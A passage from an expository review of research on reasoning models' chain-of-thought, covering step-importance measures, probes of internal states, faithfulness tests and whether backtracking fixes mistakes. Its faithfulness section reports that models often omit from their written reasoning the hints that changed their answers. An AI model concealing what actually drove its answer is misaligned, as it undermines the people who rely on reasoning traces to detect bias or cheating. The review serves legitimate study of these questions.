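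In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked at what happens inside a model during the dots. One question was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6). They applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which number each internal state favoured. In DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model, the first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

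To check whether the model used these hidden values, the researchers copied its internal state at the dots from one problem into another. With simpler sums and 100 dots, the model gave the first problem's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more probable overall. So a model can work through intermediate steps that its text doesn't show.

But Brauer and colleagues also tested written steps, on systems of equations. Each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal state just before the model wrote it down, so the text was a fairly good guide to when the model worked out each value. However, the model was following examples in a fixed format, and R1's much looser traces may not track its internal computation as closely.

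### Changing a step

The most direct way to find out whether a step matters is to change it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut off a reasoning trace just after a step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. They then slightly alter the numbers in the step and measure that probability again. The drop in probability shows how much the answer depends on the step.

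A step can matter even when *a* is small. If a trace works out the same product twice, the model can ignore an error in the second version and rely on the first. So the researchers also alter the numbers in all the earlier steps and repeat the comparison, which gives *b*. If the intact step can rescue the answer by itself, *b* will be large. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½(|*a*| + |*b*|)

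A step counts as having minimal influence if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. A revised version of the study covers eight large recent models on competition mathematics. Nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B had minimal influence, compared with about 35% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for NVIDIA's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, though some were checks.

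The scores reflect real differences in how much the steps affect the answer. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. They could also make a model use a step it would otherwise have ignored by adding a fixed pattern to its internal state while it processed the step. Whether a written step has any effect therefore depends partly on the hidden computation, as Wang would expect.

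But the score can miss essential early steps because it relies on an answer given immediately after each step. In a hard problem, an early step may be essential without making an immediate answer possible. The probability of the right answer would then be close to zero whether or not the step is changed, so the score would also be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. Later steps may matter more, but this weakness in the score would produce the same pattern.

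Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted sets of steps instead. They chose problems that a model could rarely solve without a reasoning trace, and cut each trace off once it contained enough for a correct answer. Then they removed the remaining steps one at a time, putting a step back if the model could no longer answer correctly without it. Their best method left between 18% and 31% of the steps on average, depending on the model and the problems.

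It is hard to tell from the text which steps affect the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the traces and classified steps as important or removable, and was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier that used the reasoning model's internal state at each step was right at least 80% of the time, without access to anything the model wrote afterwards.

### Starting again from a sentence

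A step can also matter because of what it leads the model to write next. To measure this, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue. For each sentence *S* in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that began with *S* and 100 that began just before it. From the second group they kept those in which the model wrote a sentence *T* with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

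importance(*S*) = D_KL[ *p*(answer | *T* in place of *S*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. A sentence is important on this measure if the model tends to reach different answers without it, and scores low if the model can reach the same answers through other steps.

The two methods gave different results. Calculations had the largest effect when the researchers forced an immediate answer, but plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had more effect than calculations when they let the model continue. Once a model has selected a calculation, the result is often already determined.

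In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was on track to answer 20. That is wrong, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence the model started converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. It later found that its two results conflicted, rechecked the arithmetic and explained the difference. The thirteenth sentence contained no result, so forcing an answer right after it would not have revealed its importance.

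This is good evidence that traces can steer a model to its answer, but it comes from only 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On such problems, a single choice can easily decide whether the model succeeds. A model that nearly always succeeds would have fewer such choices.

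### Reading the answer as it forms

Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal state, without changing the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the internal state which of four options a model will finally choose. They applied it throughout the traces of R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At the same points, they forced the model to answer and had another model judge from the text alone whether the trace had reached an answer.

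The results depended on the questions. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects and relies mostly on recall, the probe could usually predict the answer from the start of the trace, long before it was apparent from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe and the text-reading model improved over a trace, with zero meaning that they improved together. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

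One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's choice with over 90% confidence before the trace began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question involves a line of Python code. R1 first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

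The results on easy questions support the view that a model can reach an answer before its text states it. The results on hard questions fit Wang's view less well. If the hidden computation did not depend on the text, the answer should have been detectable early there too, but it emerged as the trace developed. The answer therefore probably depended on the written steps, or at least on the extra computation that writing them made possible.

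Boppana and colleagues also checked whether the answer changes when a trace appears to change course. They picked out R1's most confident MMLU traces, the 215 of 522 in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. In these, 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. For backtracking alone, the figures were 0.1% and 0.3%. These figures support the claim that such steps are about twice as common when the model is less certain, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

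The timing of backtracking was inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a marked change in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b the order was reversed, and the text tended to change before the probe's prediction did. The results also shifted when the researchers chose a different window or threshold. So backtracking is more common in uncertain traces, but a particular "wait" doesn't reliably mark a change in the answer that the probe detects. A model can also change its answer without writing "wait", as the model that reasons without a trace did.

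In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut reasoning traces off after every sentence and made the model answer, keeping only traces that had clearly helped it. The model's confidence usually rose in one large jump rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next biggest. They call the sentence that caused the biggest jump the "commitment boundary". Google's Gemma 4 typically reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

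After the boundary, the models often went on expressing doubt and rechecking, with little effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems:

| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is a little unfair because when the researchers altered the first part, they also removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no later steps in which to recover. Altering half the numbers after the boundary still changed 28% of the answers, so the model does use that text and can be misled by it. Scalena and colleagues' claim that the text has "little to no impact" is therefore too strong.

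Before the boundary, many traces passed through one or more interim answers that differed from the final one. The model held each with some confidence before dropping it. On one set of mathematics problems, these traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem again, it tended to pass through the same interim answers. At least some changes of direction in a trace therefore reflect changes in the answer the model would have given.

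The two studies disagree about why some traces continue after the answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues emphasize the question's difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues find that the choice of model matters more. Both may be right, because Scalena and colleagues left out problems the model could solve without a trace, which probably removed many of the easy questions that gave Boppana and colleagues their clearest results.

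### What a removable step shows

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that much of the text in a trace isn't useful: "You can actually take it out." The same is true of most people's notes. The mathematician Schoenfeld recorded had many bad ideas, and deleting them all from the record wouldn't damage the solution.

Deleting steps from a finished trace shows which ones the model needs to state the answer, but it may have needed many more to find it. In the puzzle of making 59 from 2, 5, 9 and 30, the failed attempt that starts with 30 × 2 contributes nothing to the final calculation. If a researcher deleted that attempt and forced an answer, the model would still output 59. But a solver who doesn't know which first move will work has to try some that fail.

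A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so it will look useless in any experiment on that trace. Checking is still useful because it would find mistakes in other traces. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 early on GPQA-Diamond, once their probe reached 80% confidence, which halved the number of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the text they cut made no difference to the result, but on a few questions it probably did.

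Because steps can be redundant, a long trace doesn't prove that a lot of reasoning took place, and a reader can't assume that every step contributed to the answer. R1's three passes through the options for "New World Order" look more like a habit than a search, because the probe's prediction never changed. People have such habits too, but a person who already knew the answer would be less likely to write that they needed to recall it.

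### Influence, validity and faithfulness

Most of these experiments measure whether a step influences the answer, which is different from whether the step is valid or faithful. Suppose three pens cost £2 and the problem is to find the price of 12. If a model writes "12 ÷ 3 = 6" and therefore answers £12, an invalid step has influenced the answer. If the model had already reached £8 before writing "4 × 2 = 8, which confirms it", that step may have had no influence, even though it is valid.

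A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when every step is valid. If the prompt mentions that the answer key gives £8, the model might choose £8 for that reason and then write out a correct calculation. Checking the calculation would not reveal this. A chain with a mistake can also be faithful, as when a model writes that 12 divided by 3 is 6 because that is the result it actually reached.

To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to one of the options. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%.

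Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so people who see only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments.

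These percentages depend partly on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might make certain considerations seem more important. If the model then writes those considerations down and relies on them, the trace correctly reports the later part of the process but omits what started it. People also give good reasons for an opinion without mentioning, or realizing, that a friend's remark started them thinking. Such an omission may matter little to someone asking whether the model reasoned, but it matters more to someone who relies on the trace to detect bias or cheating.

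Even when a trace affects the answer, readers can misunderstand how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people traces from R1 and Qwen3 on simple arithmetic problems. For each of 50 questions, participants saw one marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. The researchers had found the correct answers by removing each earlier sentence and having the model rewrite the next part. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A background in science or experience with AI made no clear difference.

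In one example, a trace about a runner contains the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without the earlier sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would probably connect "Each sprint is 60 meters" with a different earlier sentence, which gives the length of a sprint, but the model could do without that one because the original problem also gives the length.

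The participants had to predict how a small deletion would change the next sentence, which is harder than following an argument. A model might phrase that sentence differently and still reach the same answer by the same calculation. People would probably do badly if asked the same question about their own notes. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the models weren't reasoning, but a good reason not to trust one's impression of which sentences in a trace affected the answer.

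## Whether backtracking corrects mistakes

If people can't reliably tell which sentences in a trace affected the answer, they may also misjudge the word "wait", which suggests that the model has noticed a mistake. Sometimes the model then corrects a mistake, but it may also recheck a correct answer and reach it again, or replace one wrong answer with another. To find out how often rechecking helps, researchers have planted mistakes in traces, stopped models before they could recheck their work, and told models to reconsider their answers.

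### Planting a mistake

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, several groups asked language models to review their own answers. The models often improved their answers when they had outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. Without it, they seldom did, and they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The same year, Nouha Dziri and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that mistakes should spread through a chain of steps faster than a model recovers from them, so a long enough chain would almost inevitably go wrong.

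In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) directly measured models' recovery from errors in their reasoning. They had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B solve school-level word problems step by step, and kept only solutions in which every step was valid. Then they changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. One altered solution, about the legs of three spiders, ended at "3 x 8 = 22", so a model that didn't correct the error would answer 22.

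The models often reached the right answer anyway. Some repairs were visible, in that the model wrote that it had made a mistake, redid the sum, or at least wrote the correct value next. Others were silent, as in "22 legs. So, there are 24 spider legs in total", where nothing explains the change. The table gives the range across four sets of problems, as a percentage of all altered solutions.

| Model | Right answer, number off by 1 | Right answer, number off by 101 | Visible repair, off by 1 | Visible repair, off by 101 |
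|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73–79 | 94–100 | 47–72 | 81–96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58–68 | 83–97 | 1–5 | 1–3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 32–62 | 79–93 | 2–7 | 7–22 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger mistake, as one would expect if their hidden computation detected it. Recovery also depended on the evidence in the text. GPT-4 recovered in at least 95% of cases when the altered number had appeared correctly earlier. The rate was 74–79% when the number was the result of a new calculation, and it fell to 26–54% when the researchers repeated the false result later in the solution, which gave the model more evidence that the number was right.

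Claude's results show that a model can repair a mistake without writing "wait" or anything like it. Oddly, replacing ten characters of the earlier text with random ones, without changing any numbers, raised Claude's recovery rate from 62–70% to at least 98%, and nearly all of those repairs were silent. Asking Claude to be careful to notice and fix mistakes raised the rate only to 74–77%.

These conditions favoured recovery, because the models had already solved every problem once and arithmetic errors are easier to catch than misread questions. When Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had produced by itself, only seven contained a calculation error that carried through in this way. The experiment also can't show how often the models would have changed a number that was already correct.

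Reasoning models have begun to review their own work without being asked. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary models of similar size, and had GPT-4o label what each trace contained. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the test, and in 3–15% of the ordinary models' responses. Researchers can therefore study how models handle their own mistakes without inserting errors into the traces.

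### After the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion, the size of an updated R1. Another model marked every line that proposed an answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its extractions. The researchers could then see whether a trace went from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or neither between one proposed answer and the next.

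When a model proposed another answer, it was the same as the last or equally correct more than 90% of the time. For most models, fewer than 2% of the steps from one answer to the next turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful rechecking is, because the first answer to most of these problems was right, and rechecking a right answer can only confirm it. A fairer measure is the share of wrong answers that rechecking fixes, which can be roughly estimated from another of the team's experiments. They trained a small detector to recognize when Qwen3-8B had proposed an answer, and stopped the trace there. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, while the number of tokens fell by 30%. Rechecking had therefore reduced the share of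 wrong answers from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth. It removed more than half of the wrong answers on MATH-500, the easiest set (5.6% down to 2.6%), and about a sixth on the 2025 AIME (35.0% down to 29.2%).

Accuracy fell when the researchers intervened, which is good evidence that some reflection corrects mistakes. This fits the earlier finding by Boppana and colleagues that stopping R1 once its answer seems settled slightly lowers accuracy. Rechecking seems to work best on slips that a careful student would catch, and much less well when the model lacks a method for solving the problem.

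Kang and colleagues also tried to teach models to make such corrections. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces from Qwen3-8B and varied the share of traces in which a wrong answer was later corrected from none to all. This made no consistent difference to the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one, which stayed between about 4% and 6%. In a related experiment, models fine-tuned on traces with more rechecking became about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of that gain was in the first answer, so the training apparently improved their mathematics and did very little for their ability to correct mistakes.

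These figures all exclude what happens before the model proposes an answer. In the puzzle of making 59 from 2, 5, 9 and 30, a solver who starts with 30 × 2 and then backtracks hasn't yet offered a solution, so the dead end would count as part of the first try. A first try on an AIME problem can run to thousands of words and change direction many times. The study shows that reconsidering a proposed answer rarely matters, but it can't show whether backtracking before that answer does.

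### When the problem is the cause

Studies that cover the whole trace usually compare traces that contain backtracking with traces that don't. This comparison can easily mislead, because hard problems cause both backtracking and failure. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one, with these results:

| | Correct with backtracking | Correct without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
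| Easy problem | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard problem | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Both together | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Attempts with backtracking did better on each problem than attempts without it. They appear to do far worse when the results are combined, but only because most of them were on the hard problem.

Something similar affects the main result of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. They collected more than a million traces from checkpoints saved at regular intervals during training. According to GPT-4o's labels, the model used a cue such as "wait" and switched to a different approach in only 6.3% of traces. For the model they studied most, which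 has 1.5 billion parameters, 2.6% of the traces with a switch were correct, compared with 16.4% of the rest.

But more than four-fifths of those switches came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing whether it changed course or not. In mathematics alone, 14.4% of traces with a switch were correct, compared with 32.7% of those without one. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for how randomly the model chose its words, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. In crosswords, traces with a switch were correct more often by 10.5 points before adjustment, and the adjusted difference of about 3 points could have been due to chance. Problem difficulty therefore explains much of the apparent harm from switching, though some of it remains in mathematics.

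Even comparing attempts at the same problem can't show that switching approaches does harm. An attempt that has already gone wrong is more likely both to switch and to fail, so the switch may be a sign of an earlier mistake rather than the cause of the failure.

The researchers also set a stricter test for an "aha moment". At every earlier stage of training, the model must have failed the problem and seldom switched approach on it. It must now do better in traces with a switch than in its traces overall. Fewer than 2% of samples passed. DeepSeek's famous example may be real, but by this standard such moments are too rare to explain much of a model's success.

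It is unclear how much of this applies to full reasoning models. Training raised the small model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so it had learned little. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the same test on R1, but they give two incompatible figures for how often it switched, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. They also report an accuracy of about 54% for R1's traces without a switch. The best models score above 95% on that test, so something in the set-up evidently lowered R1's accuracy.

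Nyandwi and colleagues made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. They had two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason and one ordinary, attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared attempts at the same problem. In the reasoning version, attempts that contained self-correction were 27 percentage points more likely to be right than attempts that didn't. In the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. In the reasoning version, merely expressing doubt made almost no difference (0.6 points), and considering alternatives made little (4.8 points).

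Nyandwi and colleagues counted any revision of an earlier step or claim, including the correction of a slip such as "25 × 2 = 40", while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only changes of approach. That would explain why backtracking is a good sign in the first study and a bad one in the second, since a model that fixes a slip already has a sound approach, but a model that abandons its approach may not have another. The difference could also come from the models, because Qwen3-4B is much more capable than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

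The 27 points may be overstated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling the traces and may have been more likely to call a revision a correction when the trace reached that answer. The same problem affects the finding that traces whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, and the rest 20.0%, since a judge who knows that an answer is wrong will tend to find the trace overconfident. The near-zero result for expressions of doubt is harder to explain this way, because knowing the answer has little effect on whether a judge finds the word "maybe" in a trace.

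Self-correction mattered most in traces where GPT-4o found at least one fault. Among these, traces with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer. On mathematics problems, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of faulty traces, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a test of logical arguments, ordinary models did better, with 24.5% compared with 11.1% for reasoning models. Some of these right answers didn't come from correcting a mistake, because the list of faults includes skipped steps and lucky guesses, and a lucky guess is correct by definition. On the logic test, ordinary models took more shortcuts, which often led to the right answer.

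### Telling the model to wait

Inserting a cue to reconsider lets the researcher decide when the model does so, which avoids the problem that attempts differ. After their small models had answered, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each question again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, but by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

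A second attempt under unchanged conditions would on average have been no better than the first, so the cue, or the extra text that came with it, must have helped. That is a better outcome than models got from reviewing their answers in 2023. But the figures also show what the model did with answers that were already right:

| | First answers right | Of these, lost | First answers wrong | Of these, fixed |
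|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 103,000 | 23,500 (23%) | about 217,000 | 50,574 (23%) |
| Crosswords | about 8,100 | 5,004 (62%) | about 75,100 | 5,380 (7%) |

In mathematics, the model abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rate. Its accuracy still rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that started at 80% accuracy and changed its answers at these rates would drop to about 66%. The model was doing more than answering at random, since there are many ways to be wrong and changing a wrong answer to the right one is therefore harder than the reverse. But it wasn't telling its right answers from its wrong ones before it reconsidered them, much like Sam, the football fan who would have concluded that Real Madrid lost regardless of the news.

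The cue did more good when the model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives probability *p* to each token *v* that could come next, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and grows as its probabilities spread out. They averaged this over each first attempt, and the gains were larger for the most uncertain fifth. Uncertain attempts are more often wrong, so reconsidering them puts fewer right answers at risk. The model's own switches, in contrast, didn't become reliably helpful when it was uncertain. Its probabilities contained a useful signal about when to reconsider, but it didn't make good use of that signal unprompted.

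### One backtrack or many

Backtracking may also mean different things at different points in a trace. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) generated 100 traces for each of 60 AIME problems with Qwen3-8B. The same model, with its reasoning mode turned off, then scored how strongly each line of the 6,000 traces went back on earlier work. The researchers grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of one another into what they call bursts.

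Whether a trace contained a backtrack was almost no help in predicting whether it was correct. At a moderate threshold, more than 90% of correct traces and nearly all wrong ones had at least one. The first backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones (after about 2,000 words compared with 3,000 on the 2024 problems), so an early backtrack does not suggest that a trace is wrong.

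On the 2024 problems, wrong traces contained an average of 4.8 clusters, against 1.9 in correct traces. But wrong traces were also much longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752. Both had roughly one cluster for every 3,000 words, so the difference in number mostly reflects length. The researchers also compared the share of lines that backtrack in the final twentieth of each trace, which is more informative than a count. This share was 4–5% in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones.

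Late backtracking is thus a warning sign, but it may not cause the failure, since a model that still hasn't found a good answer near the end has more to revise than one that has. The comparison also pools all 60 problems, so the hard ones contribute most of the wrong traces and probably much of the late backtracking. Clusters were worse at identifying bad traces than a simple length limit. When every trace longer than 10,000 words was discarded, 82.9% of the remaining traces on the 2024 problems were correct. Filtering by clusters discarded more traces, and only 77.8% of the rest were correct. Clusters beat the length limit only when the limit was stricter.

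One of the paper's own examples shows why a cluster can't be taken as a sign of confusion. The problem requires finding the smallest number *m* for which *m*⁴ + 1 is a multiple of 17². The model tried numbers of the form 2 + 17*t* and got an equation with −16 on the right-hand side instead of −17. That equation has no solution, but a theorem called Hensel's lemma guarantees that some *t* works. After stating this contradiction, the model wrote, "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." Within a few lines, it correctly located the error in its expansion of (2 + 17*t*)⁴ + 1, where it had left out the 1.

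The researchers count these lines as a burst, and the trace ended in a wrong answer, 134 instead of 110. But 134⁴ + 1 is a multiple of 17², so the model seems to have repaired the mistake and then overlooked a smaller solution. The backtracking responded to a real contradiction and found its source, but it counts as part of a failure in statistics based on the final answer.

### Changing an answer without words

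*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* is also relevant to what triggers a change of direction. It studies a model that answers multiple-choice questions without writing a trace. The model passes its internal state through the same few layers 30 times, and its preferred answer can change along the way. When asked how to classify a starfish, it first favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm".

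When the model reversed itself, it dropped the most tempting wrong option 72% of the time. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but one in three is a fairer baseline because the paper's figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%. Those figures also imply that the model never abandoned a correct answer in the recorded reversals, which is better evidence that backtracking corrects mistakes than the 72% rate. By contrast, the small mathematics model gave up nearly a quarter of its correct answers when told to reconsider.

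The researchers who tracked this model also varied the difficulty of its questions by replacing the wrong options with ones unrelated to the topic. The model's preferences took 54% more passes to settle with plausible options than with unrelated ones, and they never settled when the researchers removed the correct option. Because the questions themselves stayed the same, the longer search must have come from the competing answers.

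That part of the experiment concerns how long the model searched, not whether its reversals helped. The model's accuracy was 34% higher on questions where it reversed itself than on the rest, but this is a correlation, and the questions may have differed in other ways. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and answered 260 questions, so it is far from certain that larger models or open-ended problems would show the same pattern. Still, the reversals usually led away from the option that a careless reader would choose.

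### One long search or many short ones

Backtracking can also be a useful way to search, even if the model is poor at spotting mistakes. The alternative is to start over several times and keep the best attempt. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compares the two using equal amounts of compute. The researchers trained one set of small models on records of a program's search, including its dead ends, and another set on correct solutions alone. For each problem, the first set wrote one long trace and the second made many short attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

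Many short attempts worked better than one long search on Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target number, but one long search worked better on Sudoku. Part of the explanation is that computation grows faster than the length of the text. A model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so a text of *T* tokens requires about *T*(*T* + 1)/2 comparisons. One trace of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million comparisons, while eight attempts of 500 tokens need about 1 million altogether, so a long search has to produce better results to make up for the extra computation.

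Backtracking can correct mistakes when a solution has many steps. Countdown with four numbers takes three moves, whereas a hard Sudoku has more than 50 empty cells. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete three steps without a mistake in 86% of attempts, but fifty steps in only 8%. Starting again throws away every correct step, while going back to the last doubtful one keeps most of them. To test whether the number of steps mattered, the researchers chained two Countdown puzzles together, which narrowed the advantage of short attempts and in some cases reversed it. For their 38-million-parameter model, filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku narrowed the advantage of the long search, though results for a smaller model were unclear.

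On ordinary Countdown, the backtracking models had also learned the program's inefficiencies. Puzzles that led the program to many dead ends tended to lead the model to many as well. The models trained on solutions alone needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles they solved. The backtracking model matched them when it was made to skip one written step of each search, so some of what it wrote was unnecessary. Reinforcement learning then changed how the model searched. Its dead ends no longer matched the program's, and it solved nearly 70% of new puzzles, compared with the program's 57%.

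Short attempts benefited in this experiment from an outside check that is often unavailable elsewhere. A program can check a Countdown solution instantly, so the researchers could pick out the one correct attempt among dozens. Choosing the most common answer instead gave roughly the accuracy of a single attempt. When nothing outside the model can check the answer, someone has to choose which attempt to trust, and if the model chooses, it is again judging its own work.

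### Repair and habit

If backtracking repairs mistakes, it should be more common on hard problems, where there are more mistakes to repair. But Kang and colleagues found that the models they studied rechecked less on hard problems than on easy ones, where they proposed an answer early and then returned to it repeatedly. Part of the reason may be that a model that spends most of its trace finding an answer has less room left to check it. Still, models that rechecked mainly where mistakes were likely would be unlikely to do most of their rechecking on the easiest problems.

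R1's behaviour with ordinary sentences supports the same conclusion. Marjanović and colleagues found that its traces grew longer for sentences that people find hard to follow, as one might hope, but that it also repeated itself over simple comparison sentences. For each mathematics problem, they found a range of trace lengths at which R1 is most accurate, and beyond which it is much less accurate. Attempts that are already going wrong tend to run long, so this doesn't prove that the extra text lowers accuracy. Limiting the number of tokens, however, cut the cost of running R1 considerably and barely affected accuracy, so a lot of the rumination does little to improve its answers.

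Larger models seem to depend less on self-correction, but they still do it often. Nyandwi and colleagues compared models of one family, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with pictures. Among the smallest reasoning models, responses with self-correction were 30 percentage points more likely to be right than those without it. For the largest model, the difference was only 6 points, yet 61% of its responses still contained self-correction. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and it would probably have reached the right answer without many of its corrections.

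A revision is most likely to be a repair when something in the text gives the model a reason to make it. GPT-4 recovered most reliably when the correct number was still in the text for comparison, and Qwen3-8B went back to its expansion because its result contradicted a theorem. In both cases the revision concerned a particular step and changed what followed. Returning to an earlier position in a deep search is also useful, even if no statement was false, because it saves the solver from starting again.

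Rechecking a finished answer by the same route looks more like habit. R1 gives a clear example in the robe problem, where it repeatedly reread "half that much" although nothing prompted the rereading and it changed nothing. Expressions of doubt that lead to no revision also look like habit, because they were almost unrelated to success when researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Yet a habit of checking can still catch mistakes. Qwen3-8B rechecked its answers whether or not they needed it, and this eliminated about a fifth of its wrong answers.

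## Whether models learned to backtrack by copying people

A model that rechecks its answers whether or not they need it could have learned this habit in several ways. Base models learn from web pages and books in which people change their minds, so they may have copied backtracking from people. Developers also fine-tune models on traces that another model wrote, which passes the habit on indirectly. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have strengthened backtracking because attempts that contained it reached the right answer more often.

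All of these can be true of the same model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen backtracking that already appears in some of the model's attempts at a problem. If the model backtracks in four of 16 attempts, and three of those succeed while most of the others fail, training will make it backtrack more often. A phrase that the model first copied from a web forum can therefore become common because it helps the model reach correct answers.

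### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

The case for reinforcement learning began with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates its "aha moment" with a trace from partway through training. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of

√(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* > 1

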